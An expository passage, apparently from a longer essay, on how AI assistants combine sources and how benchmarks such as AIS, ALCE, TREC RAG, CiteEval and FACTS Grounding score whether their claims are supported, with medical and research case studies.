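The evidence against such a conclusion may even sit in one of the sources cited for it. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a trial in which Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide, another drug for irregular heartbeats, to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for testing had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 lorcainide patients had died, against 1 on placebo. Cowley and colleagues concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic and added that they had not designed the study to measure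 survival. An assistant could quote the first half of that accurately, join it to the fact that arrhythmias predict death, and recommend a drug on which nine times as many patients had died. (Ten deaths are too few to settle much, but they hardly support the recommendation.)

People later stretched CAST's own result in much the same way. Its findings, according to the preliminary report, might not apply to other patients. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, practice guidelines nevertheless extended them to propafenone, a related drug, and to forms of heart disease for which there were no relevant data. Caution was understandable after so many deaths, but CAST supports a warning only about the drugs and patients it studied.

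*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that philosophers usually take the case to show that statistical evidence from trials is better than reasoning about mechanisms, which is how Howick presents it. Holman replies that the case is an example of massive sponsorship bias, in which the drug companies' financial interests shaped the evidence, and that it doesn't give sufficient grounds for ranking one type of evidence above the other. If Holman is right, someone combining published sources is worse off than Howick's version suggests, because they may reason carefully and still be misled by which studies exist.

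### One name, two people

An argument also becomes invalid if a word changes meaning between sources. Names are especially prone to this. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, cite a biography of Dick Hanley, written by the open model Llama-2-13b-chat, which states that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the first belongs to a swimmer and the second to a different Dick Hanley, known for American football. A reader would have no reason to suspect from the biography that it describes two men.

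Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people. For each name, they retrieved five 100-word passages and told a model to write a biography using only those passages, with citations. The models were working under a grounding rule, and they could see the passages' titles, which often included a label such as "(Swimmer)".

The usual way to score such a biography, called FActScore, splits it into short claims and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports. The Hanley biography scores 100%. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, matches each group to one Wikipedia page, and checks the claims against that page alone. The swimmer's page doesn't support the claim about the footballer's death, so the score drops.

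Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would recognize | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. ChatGPT usually wrote about the different people separately, while Llama merged them into one. Llama scores better than Tulu on the first measure and worse on the second. Chiang and Lee attribute this reversal to Llama copying sentences from the retrieved passages, which made each claim accurate but did not keep the people separate.

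The percentages are mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and today's are far more capable. But the scoring has the same weakness with any model, because a method that checks each claim separately will give full marks to any mixture of true claims. A rule that allowed only quotation wouldn't have prevented the false impression in the Hanley biography, since a writer can create the same impression by placing two accurate quotations next to each other.

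Chiang and Lee considered only confused identities. They point out that a connecting word can also combine true claims into a false one, and give the deliberately silly example that Tokyo has 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. The "but" and "only" in Wikipedia's United Nations sentences do the same thing less obviously.

### True events in a false order

A writer can also imply a false conclusion without using connecting words. Readers generally assume that events happened in the order the writer tells them, and that earlier events help to explain later ones. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a set of false narratives that exploit these assumptions. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. Moving the outing to the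 start makes it seem to have provoked the violence, and shifts some of the blame to Amy.

Zheng and colleagues began with 1,303 television transcripts and book passages, each paired with an accurate summary. They had GPT-4o-mini break each summary into a chronological list of events. They then shuffled the list and had the model write a new summary, adding one event at a time as though it came next. They told it to avoid unnecessary linking phrases.

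They measured the shuffling by counting the pairs of events in the wrong order and dividing by the total number of pairs. Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a score of 0.1. Scores from 0.05 to 0.15 make up the hardest of the four levels, because the false summary is almost identical to the true one. The easiest level runs from 0.80 to 0.90, close to a complete reversal. People checked 200 false summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events intact while changing the overall meaning.

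Zheng and colleagues then tested whether automatic checkers could tell the accurate summaries from the false ones. The scores below are roughly the percentage of times a checker rates an accurate summary above a false one, so guessing would score 50.

| Checker | Method | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Checks each small claim | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| ROUGE-L | Compares wording | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
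| AlignScore | Checks each sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Reads the whole summary | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Reads the whole summary | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reads the whole summary | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | Checks claims and their order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing with GPT-4o-mini as its checker, but the same model scored almost 14 points higher when it read each summary whole. Splitting a text into claims makes checking more precise in other respects, but it discards the order of the claims, which is the only thing wrong with these summaries.

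Zheng and colleagues tried to fix this with DoveScore, which separates events from timeless facts, such as that octopuses have three hearts. It multiplies the share of correct events by a measure of how well their order matches the source. Suppose a summary contains eight events and two timeless facts, all correct, but 60 per cent of the pairs of events are in the wrong order. The summary would score 1 on FActScore but 0.52 on DoveScore (0.8 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1). In practice, DoveScore beat GPT-4o-mini's plain reading by only one point on average. It did slightly worse at the hardest level, where the checker must reconstruct the true sequence almost perfectly to notice an error.

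The results are limited because a language model wrote all the false summaries, which may not resemble human propaganda or a research assistant's mistakes. The checkers were also mostly small models, even for 2025, and a current model reading the whole text would probably score much higher. But a stronger model wouldn't fix a method that ignores order. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) introduces another test of this kind, ChronoFake, which puts real events from Wikipedia into a false chronology.

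MontageLie also doesn't measure how often models make these errors by accident, since Zheng and colleagues had the model make them deliberately. For *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers split biographies into separate claims and had a small model, Llama-3 8B, merge claims back into prose. If both steps had worked perfectly, every claim in the result would have been true. Instead, 94.4 and 92.7 per cent were true for biographies originally written by two different models. The researchers examined 20 faulty outputs, blamed the merging for 5 of them, and concluded that merging only rarely adds errors. Their results are better evidence about invented details than about errors of order or identity if, as is usual, they scored the claims one at a time.

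### Fish oil and cold fingers

One of the best arguments for synthesis comes from 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two sets of medical articles. One set reported that dietary fish oil changes the blood and blood vessels in several ways, such as making the blood less viscous. The other dealt with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the vessels of the fingers and toes overreact to cold and cut off blood flow. Some of those articles reported that patients had abnormally viscous blood. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help them, an idea he could not find anywhere in print.

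Swanson and Smalheiser explain in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996) that the two sets of articles didn't cite each other, and other authors didn't cite them together. Specialists read within their own field, so a connection between fields can go unnoticed even though both halves are publicly available. The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the number of articles. A strict rule against synthesis would stop an assistant from mentioning any such connection until somebody else had published it.

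Two years later, researchers at Albany Medical College reported a trial, with full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then tested their hands in progressively colder water. In the fish oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, benefited. At the start, cold water brought on attacks in 11 patients in the fish oil group. It later failed to do so in 5 of them, compared with 1 of 9 patients taking olive oil. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), a letter to the journal that had published one of his papers on the idea, Swanson said that the trial supported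 his main point about separate literatures.

It was better evidence for his point about where ideas can come from than for fish oil as a treatment. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) pooled the available trials, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the trials were old and of poor quality, so this isn't strong evidence that fish oil doesn't work. EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* (2024) still lists fish oil among "other proposed" treatments and names no principal one. After almost forty years, Swanson's inference remains a reasonable idea supported by one small, encouraging trial.

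Like the reasoning that CAST refuted, his was that a treatment might help with an illness because it changes something associated with that illness. Fish oil reduces blood viscosity, which accompanies Raynaud's, just as the drugs reduced extra heartbeats, which accompanied sudden death. A reader could not tell from the arguments alone that one would lead to a modest benefit in its first trial and the other to dozens of deaths.

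This form of inference also produces far too many candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes software that lists everything connected to Raynaud's through shared intermediate terms. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared terms and 1,512th by a more refined statistical measure. Swanson didn't work from a list like this, so the comparison is not quite fair to him, but it gives some idea of how many other inferences of the same kind someone could have drawn. He chose fish oil by reading the articles and judging the physiology. Swanson and Smalheiser say that recognizing a meaningful connection takes a high level of expertise in the subject.

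Swanson's inference was legitimate because he published it as a hypothesis, with the evidence for each link, so that doctors could see its basis and test it. He and Smalheiser write that the point of joining two literatures is not to "prove" a link but to draw attention to one "that may be worth investigating". In 1986, an assistant that told a patient "fish oil relieves Raynaud's" could have cited the same articles as one that suggested a trial.

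By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had published seven such hypotheses. One linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections, and more than a dozen groups of researchers later reported evidence for it. Another concerned indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug that some studies suggested might protect against Alzheimer's disease. The two men found an indirect connection suggesting that it could worsen patients' mental functioning, and they alerted neuroscientists because apparently nobody had reported this possibility. Smalheiser's *Rediscovering Don Swanson* (2017) says that laboratory researchers have since used Swanson's method successfully, though Smalheiser had worked on it with him and calls the essay informal and personal.

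### Systematic reviews

Medicine also has a form of synthesis, the systematic review, that aims to do more than suggest hypotheses. Before seeing the studies' results, researchers write a protocol that specifies the question, the databases they will search, which studies qualify, which outcomes count and how they will combine the findings. If the studies are similar enough, they may calculate a weighted average of the results, a method called meta-analysis.

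The 2009 review of Raynaud's treatments illustrates the choices involved in combining sources. It searched three medical databases for randomized trials, found 20, sorted them into nine types of treatment and pooled the trials within each type. It calculated, for instance, that laser therapy prevented an average of about one attack per patient every two weeks compared with a sham treatment. That average is a new conclusion drawn from several sources. Wikipedia's rules would let an editor cite the review for it but not calculate it from the trials.

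Fixing the rules early matters because there are so many results to choose from. Cowley and colleagues' lorcainide trial compared the drug with a placebo on sixteen secondary measures at three points in time, which makes 48 comparisons. Someone who looked at all 48 before deciding which to report could find one to support almost any argument. A protocol that named deaths within six weeks as the outcome would have removed that choice. It would also have ruled out inferring survival from heart rhythm, the inference that misled people about encainide and flecainide. Readers who dislike a protocol can at least see its rules, add the studies it excluded, and repeat the calculation.

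An assistant answering an ordinary question does nearly the opposite. It searches, reads, searches again based on what it found, and decides which evidence is relevant after it has seen the findings. A user could specify in advance which studies qualify and which outcome matters, and ask for a list of everything excluded. That would make the answer easier to audit, though someone would still have to check that the assistant followed the instructions.

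Rules can't improve the underlying studies. The 2009 review had only three trials of essential fatty acids. That category can include both evening primrose oil and fish oil, so a pooled result may not hold for either. The review found the literature inconclusive on most treatments and called for better trials.

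## How support is tested and scored

Developers who compare AI systems have to check thousands of answers against their sources, so they need a written rule for what counts as support and, usually, software that can apply it. Because the rules and software differ between tests, a correct inference, such as that the town had no public pool open in April, can get full marks on one test and none on another.

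### The "according to" test

Much of this work builds on Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework first posted by Rashkin and colleagues in 2021 that makes the "according to this passage" test more precise. Under AIS, a statement *s* made at a particular time is attributable to a set of passages *P*, supplied by the system with the statement, if a "generic hearer" would agree, "with a chosen level of confidence", that according to *P*, *s*. The time matters for statements such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was false in 2010 and is true now.

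The statement must also make sense on its own. "He was 25 years old" does not, so the hearer fills in the missing details from the conversation and judges the resulting paraphrase, "Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out." Linguists call such a paraphrase an explicature. A sentence whose meaning is unclear even in context fails without being checked against the source.

The definition relies on a generic hearer, but no real person is one, and Rashkin and colleagues expect judgements to vary with raters' cultural background and expertise. They also don't specify how confident the hearer must be. A hospital could require near certainty, while a film website might accept "probably".

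AIS allows inferences. Harrison's age counts as supported although the source gives only dates, and several passages can jointly support a conclusion that takes more than one step, including arithmetic. But raters must apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. These two principles conflict over the 558-minute total for *The Lord of the Rings*, which depends on knowing what the trilogy includes. Rashkin and colleagues list the total among the difficult cases without giving a verdict, and they let users of the framework decide how far an answer may depart from quotation.

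The instructions are clearer about small additions. In one example, a source says the New York subway opened in 1904, and an answer that says "late 1904" fails because the source doesn't support "late", even though the subway did open that October. An answer also fails if its wording is misleading or it omits important context. Raters judged each summary as a whole, because parts that a source supports separately can convey something different when combined.

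Raters judged each answer in two stages. They first read the answer and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decided whether the whole answer was understandable. They then saw the source and decided whether it fully supported everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because raters who could see it might use it to fill gaps in an unclear answer. Five people rated each item, and the majority judgment was used.

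Any two raters agreed about support 88 to 92 per cent of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was between 0.69 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two of the researchers also judged 50 examples from each of two tasks. They tended to be stricter than the raters, and chance-corrected agreement between the two groups was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61. For instance, the raters accepted an answer about John Mayer whose source mostly called him "mayer", but the researchers did not.

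The results are old, but they show what kinds of text score well. Small models trained to answer questions from a passage produced attributable answers about 87 per cent of the time with the passage and 22 to 25 per cent without it. News summaries that copied sentences from the article scored 99 per cent, those that a model wrote in its own words scored 87, and the highlights that journalists had written for the same articles scored 54. One of these highlights mentioned that Blackpool were bottom of their football league, which the article left out, probably because its writer expected sports readers to know.

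### Citation coverage and precision

Even experienced raters took more than four minutes over each summary. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) replaced human raters with software in ALCE, a benchmark described in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. A system answers 3,000 questions from 100-word passages, with up to three citations per sentence. The scoring relies on a function, φ, which equals 1 if a text entails a sentence and 0 if it doesn't.

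Citation coverage, which ALCE calls citation recall, depends on all of a sentence's citations together. If *C* is the set of passages cited for a sentence *s*, then

coverage(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0.

The answer's coverage is the average over its sentences. Citation precision concerns each citation separately. A cited passage *c* is irrelevant if it doesn't entail the sentence and the other citations entail the sentence without it:

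φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a coverage of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Precision is the average of these scores over all the citations in the answer.

Suppose an assistant writes that the three films last 558 minutes in all, and that φ can do the addition and recognizes the trilogy. The scores depend on what it cites:

| Passages cited for the total | Coverage | Precision |
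|---|---|---|
| Three passages, each giving one film's running time | 1 | 3 out of 3 |
| Only two of those passages | 0 | 0 out of 2 |
| One passage giving all three times, and one giving a single time | 1 | 1 out of 2 |
| Two passages that both give the first two times, and one giving the third | 1 | 1 out of 3 |

In the top row, no single passage supports the total, but removing any one leaves the sum incomplete, so all three count as relevant. ALCE therefore gives full marks to a correct synthesis. If the assistant omits one citation, the other two also lose their marks, even though both are accurate and useful.

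The bottom row shows a flaw. Each of the two overlapping passages counts as irrelevant because the other could replace it, but removing both would leave the total unsupported. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks citations that support only part of a sentence. The method does not penalize a second passage that supports the whole sentence, because people often cite more than one source for an important claim.

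The same synthesis can lose points under a different scoring method. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. To save money, the organizers judged only the first passage cited for each sentence, giving 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The film total could get half a point at most, because its first cited passage would give only one running time. An assistant would therefore score better by avoiding conclusions that need two sources.

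Now consider a sentence that uses both documents about the swimming pools:

> In April, with both of the town's public pools shut, membership of the private Seaview club doubled.

The council report and the newspaper together entail every part of the assistant's sentence, and neither does so alone, so ALCE should give it perfect coverage and precision. But most readers will conclude that swimmers joined Seaview *because* the pools were shut, which the documents don't establish. If the assistant wrote "because", φ should return 0 and the sentence would score zero. A change of wording can therefore move the score from one extreme to the other while leaving readers with much the same belief.

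A human rater who followed the AIS instructions could still fail the sentence as misleading. ALCE's formula has no separate check for misleading sentences. It scores sentences one at a time, so it could also miss a false order of events, as in MontageLie.

A system can easily get high citation scores by copying. Gao and colleagues returned the first retrieved passage as the answer, cited that same passage, and got almost perfect coverage and precision. ALCE guards against this by also scoring fluency and correctness. The copied passage was unnaturally long for an answer, and its first two sentences alone left out too much of what the question asked for.

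Answers with less support can still be more useful, as measured by correctness. On how and why questions from the forum Reddit, ChatGPT had a coverage of 51.1 per cent when it wrote from five passages. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, coverage fell to 15.5 per cent, but the answers contained 18.6 per cent of the expected claims, compared with 12.0 per cent when it wrote from the passages.

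### How software decides what a source entails

Gao and colleagues used TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model, as φ. Its developers had trained it on pairs of texts labelled for whether one entails the other. Given the cited passages and the sentence, it judges whether the passages entail the sentence. TRUE agreed with human annotators on 85.1 per cent of coverage judgements and 77.6 per cent of precision judgements, or 0.698 and 0.525 after correction for chance. Part of the gap arises because people could answer "partially supports", an option that TRUE lacks.

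These figures don't show how well TRUE would handle the film total. ALCE's questions often need material from several passages, but they don't cover mathematics or multi-step reasoning.

Newer checkers of this kind are smaller and more accurate. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) compares several on ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims with sources. The scores are F1, which combines how many of the cases a checker finds with how often its findings are right. ClearCheck, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 84 out of 100, and MiniCheck, with 7 billion, scored 81.2. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model not specially trained for the task, scored 69.8.

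Yuan and colleagues object that the specialized checkers return only a yes or a no. Their own model, which matched GPT-4o-mini at 69.0, also shows which words it compared in the source and the claim, its reasoning and the type of error. The six types are an exaggerated number, a reversed negation, a widened scope, a shifted date, a swapped name and a fabrication. None of these quite fits the guess about why swimmers joined Seaview, where every fact is right but the source doesn't state the causal link.

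The other common approach is to have a general-purpose language model judge support by following written instructions. For the TREC competition, GPT-4o was given one sentence and one passage and had to choose full, partial or no support, without explaining why. The instructions suggested checking whether "according to the citation" could go before the sentence. This approach makes the standard easier to change, because a developer can rewrite the instructions without training a new model. But two studies that both report "support" may have used quite different instructions.

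### How far judges agree with people

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. GPT-4o and the judges chose the same one of the three labels for 56 per cent of the pairs. They would have agreed on about 34 per cent if they had used each label as often as they did, but at random. The judges were stricter, choosing "no support" for 2,338 pairs, against 1,211 for GPT-4o. On another 4,165 pairs, where people could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement rose to 72 per cent. Some of that rise probably occurred because people tend to accept a label they are shown.

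The researchers then asked another person to judge 537 of the disagreements again. This person chose GPT-4o's label about half the time and the original human's label about a third of the time. The human judges had sometimes missed a statement in the middle of a passage. For example, one answer said that the singers Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the human judge marked the passage as no support even though it gave both ages. At other times the human judges seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o tended to overlook the end of a sentence, to confuse similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists", and to give a passage partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme.

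Much of the disagreement concerned partial support. One answer claimed that Swift had become more discerning about relationships as she matured, and the passage quoted someone calling her "way less naive". GPT-4o judged this to be partial support, while the human judge found no support. Either verdict is defensible, depending on how much inference one allows.

Asking a second language model to confirm the verdict may not help much, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. On the disputed pairs, Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the original human judges.

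Studies from 2026 found closer agreement. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three judges against two annotators, each of whom labelled about a hundred claims. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the first annotator on 90 per cent of claims and the second on 95 per cent. GPT-5.2 agreed with them on 82 and 94 per cent, and Grok 4.1 Fast on 80 and 90 per cent.

The two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8 per cent of 49 claims, so the best judge agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini sorted citation failures along five dimensions. Its agreement with the majority of three people, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.788 to 0.879.

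Better models explain at most part of the improvement since the TREC study, because GPT-4o-mini is a smaller relative of the GPT-4o judge that did much worse there. The newer task also offers only "supported" and "unsupported", which avoids the middle category that caused so much trouble at TREC, and clear definitions make classification easier for both people and models.

### Errors on inferred claims

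High agreement on an ordinary mix of claims can hide poor results on inferences, because most tests contain few inferences. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on examples from nine datasets and kept about 24,000 explanations whose verdicts matched the datasets' labels. In most of these, the model found a matching statement in the document. Combining several pieces of information was much less common overall, although one dataset required it about half the time. Step-by-step checking accounted for no more than about 0.9 per cent of any dataset. These figures may understate how much reasoning the datasets need, because the researchers discarded the 21 per cent of examples where the verdict didn't match the label, and these were probably harder than average.

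In their illustration, a document gives the boiling point of water as 212°F and the claim gives it as 100°C. MiniCheck, despite its good scores elsewhere, rejects the claim. A model with only 1 billion parameters, trained to write out its reasoning, accepts it. (Its reasoning includes the remark that 100°C is equivalent to 100°F, which it corrects a sentence later. A right verdict doesn't guarantee a sound explanation.)

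On general claims, the small model's most common mistake was accepting a false claim that shared many words with the document. On scientific claims, 41 per cent of its errors came from rejecting a claim just because the document did not spell out every part. A larger model would make fewer mistakes, and perhaps different ones. Still, a model with these tendencies may accept a false inference because it reuses the source's words, or reject a sound one because it is worded differently.

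*Peerify* (2026), which tests whether models can verify what peer reviewers claim about research papers, also found that they were too strict. Its researchers inspected 150 errors on claims whose correct label they knew for certain. In 83, the model had found the right passage but did not label the claim supported, because one detail, such as an exact count, did not appear word for word.

The strongest model was right only 44 and 54 per cent of the time on two sets where many claims needed several steps of reasoning over scattered evidence. Giving the models the whole paper did not help, so the difficulty lay in the reasoning or in the claims themselves, many of which mixed fact with interpretation.

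Sometimes the judge is right to fail a conclusion but the conclusion is still sound. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined solutions to reasoning problems in which people had cited the premises for each step. Of the 230 claims it found that did not follow from their cited premises, 191 (83 per cent) did follow from the problem's full set of premises, so the writer had reached a valid conclusion but cited too little. The share could be lower for assistants, whose questions don't come with a list of premises that settles the answer. But a low coverage score can reflect careless citation as well as bad reasoning, and a developer needs to know which to fix.

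A judge's verdict can also contradict its reasoning. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists several claims that a language model marked "supported" after reasoning that the evidence refuted them. Software that reads only the verdict will count these as successes. In another case, the model had a description of some rules but answered that there was not enough information, because it did not judge from the description whether the rules were "very strict".

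### FACTS Grounding

Companies also use judges of this kind to rank their models. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes a benchmark from Google DeepMind that gives a model a document and a request, then checks whether the model's long answer makes only claims the document supports. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, the original version had 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

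Three models from different companies judged each response twice (Google DeepMind, 2024). They first checked whether it properly addressed the request and disqualified it if it didn't, even if everything in it was correct. Then they checked whether the document supported it. Without the first check, a model could score well by copying one safe sentence from the document, much like the copied passages in ALCE.

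Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version with 83.6 per cent. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, introduced a second version with improved judges, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. They also tested how well the models answered factual questions from memory. These are some of the results from December 2025:

| Model | Grounding in a document (%) | Facts from memory (%) |
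|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

The margin of error for grounding scores is about two points, or three for Claude. The table shows that staying within a document is a separate skill from knowing facts. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual knowledge but lower on grounding. GPT-5.1 also scored much lower on grounding than GPT-5, so newer models aren't necessarily better at it. All three companies have since released stronger models, so the table doesn't show which assistant is best today.

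FACTS Grounding excludes tasks that need mathematics or complex reasoning. A high score therefore shows that a model rarely adds unsupported material when the task requires little reasoning, but not that it draws sound conclusions from its documents.

### Where each sentence comes from

The tests so far compare a sentence with sources. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that some sentences shouldn't have a source at all. Their framework first asks annotators where each sentence of an answer comes from. They applied it to 1,200 answers from four models, with these results:

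| Origin | Share of sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's query | 0.6% | A sentence that restates the question |
| Retrieved text | 87.0% | A fact from one of the passages |
| Earlier sentences of the answer | 9.3% | "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories" |
| The model's own knowledge | 3.1% | The formula of phenol, when the passages give only its molar mass |

Annotators then rate the citations from 1 to 5, but only for sentences that come from retrieved text. They compare the cited passages with others the assistant could have cited. For example, a science-fiction film script may support a sentence about inertia, but if a physics book was also available, the assistant should have cited the book.

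Sentences that draw on earlier parts of the answer matter most for inferences. The calorie figure for the Oreo appears in no source. The assistant worked it out from figures it had just given, and a reader can check the calculation without opening anything. ALCE would score the sentence 0 for having no citation, and so would the TREC method. CiteEval exempts it. (Not all of the 9.3 per cent are inferences. The category also includes remarks such as "I cannot find an answer from your documents".)

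Partly because of such exemptions, Xu and colleagues' automatic version of CiteEval matched human ratings of individual sentences more closely than ALCE's coverage measure did. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.41 for ALCE, or 0.61 when ALCE used GPT-4o as the judge. The comparison somewhat favours CiteEval because the human raters followed its guidelines, which also cover redundant citations and the quality of sources, so the gap doesn't show that ALCE is that much worse at detecting support.

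But CiteEval leaves the calorie sentence out of the score even if the arithmetic is wrong, because it evaluates citations and not reasoning. The score therefore depends on how the assistant arranges its answer. If the assistant writes "In April the town had no public pool open" and cites both documents, CiteEval treats the sentence as coming from retrieved text and rates its citations. If the assistant instead describes each closure in its own cited sentence and then adds "So the town had no public pool open in April", CiteEval probably treats the last sentence as reasoning from the earlier ones and doesn't rate it. The false conclusion "So swimmers joined Seaview" could go unrated in the same way.

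One remedy would be to use φ to test whether the answer's earlier sentences entail the conclusion, and to check those sentences against their sources separately. The April conclusion would then pass without its own citation, and the Seaview conclusion would fail. This method would still depend on judges that are weakest at this kind of reasoning, but checking a short conclusion against the two or three sentences before it is much easier than checking it against evidence scattered through long documents.

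## How assistants go beyond their sources, and how often

A citation score counts an invented statistic and a missing "according to the senator" as the same failure. Researchers who read the failing sentences one by one have found that outright invention is often the smaller part of the problem. In many cases, the assistant found a suitable document but claimed more than the document supports.

### Opinions turned into facts

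Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested how well three tools could help a reporter with a large pile of documents. The tools included ChatGPT and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers on the fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They asked each tool five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for details of particular court cases. Each tool answered with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

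| Tool | Answers with an unsupported claim | Average number of such claims in those answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 |

(The paper prints the first two counts the other way round. That looks like a slip, since ChatGPT could give only ten answers, and the percentages are the same either way.)

That makes about 36 unsupported claims. Several contained made-up quotations, but most had no invented names or numbers. Some described a document in a way its text didn't support, such as "written for a general audience". Others left out who had made a claim. A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and concerns quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertions. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" without saying by whom.

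Leaving out the speaker's name can make a claim fail the "according to" test. A transcript of the hearing supports "the senator called TikTok dangerous" but not "TikTok is dangerous", because it records only that someone said so. Readers also need the name to decide how much weight to give the opinion. The mistake is hard to spot because every word of the unsupported claim may appear in the document.

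Only one person annotated the answers, which all concerned one topic. NotebookLM's lower rate is based on 15 answers and could be due to chance. Hagar and colleagues treat the results as a guide to the kinds of error a journalist will meet, not as precise rates.

### Conclusions broader than the study

Scientific abstracts usually report past results in particular people, and summaries tend to omit those limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They looked for three changes, paraphrased in the examples below.

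| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From specific to general | At two named weekly doses, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes. |
| From past to present | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats. | Coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats. |
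| From description to advice | The results support using the Mediterranean diet for patients who already have heart disease. | Such patients should consider the Mediterranean diet as a preferred option. |

They also tried three prompts. One asked only for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The next table gives results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion of this kind.

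| Model | Broad summaries, plain request | Step by step | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

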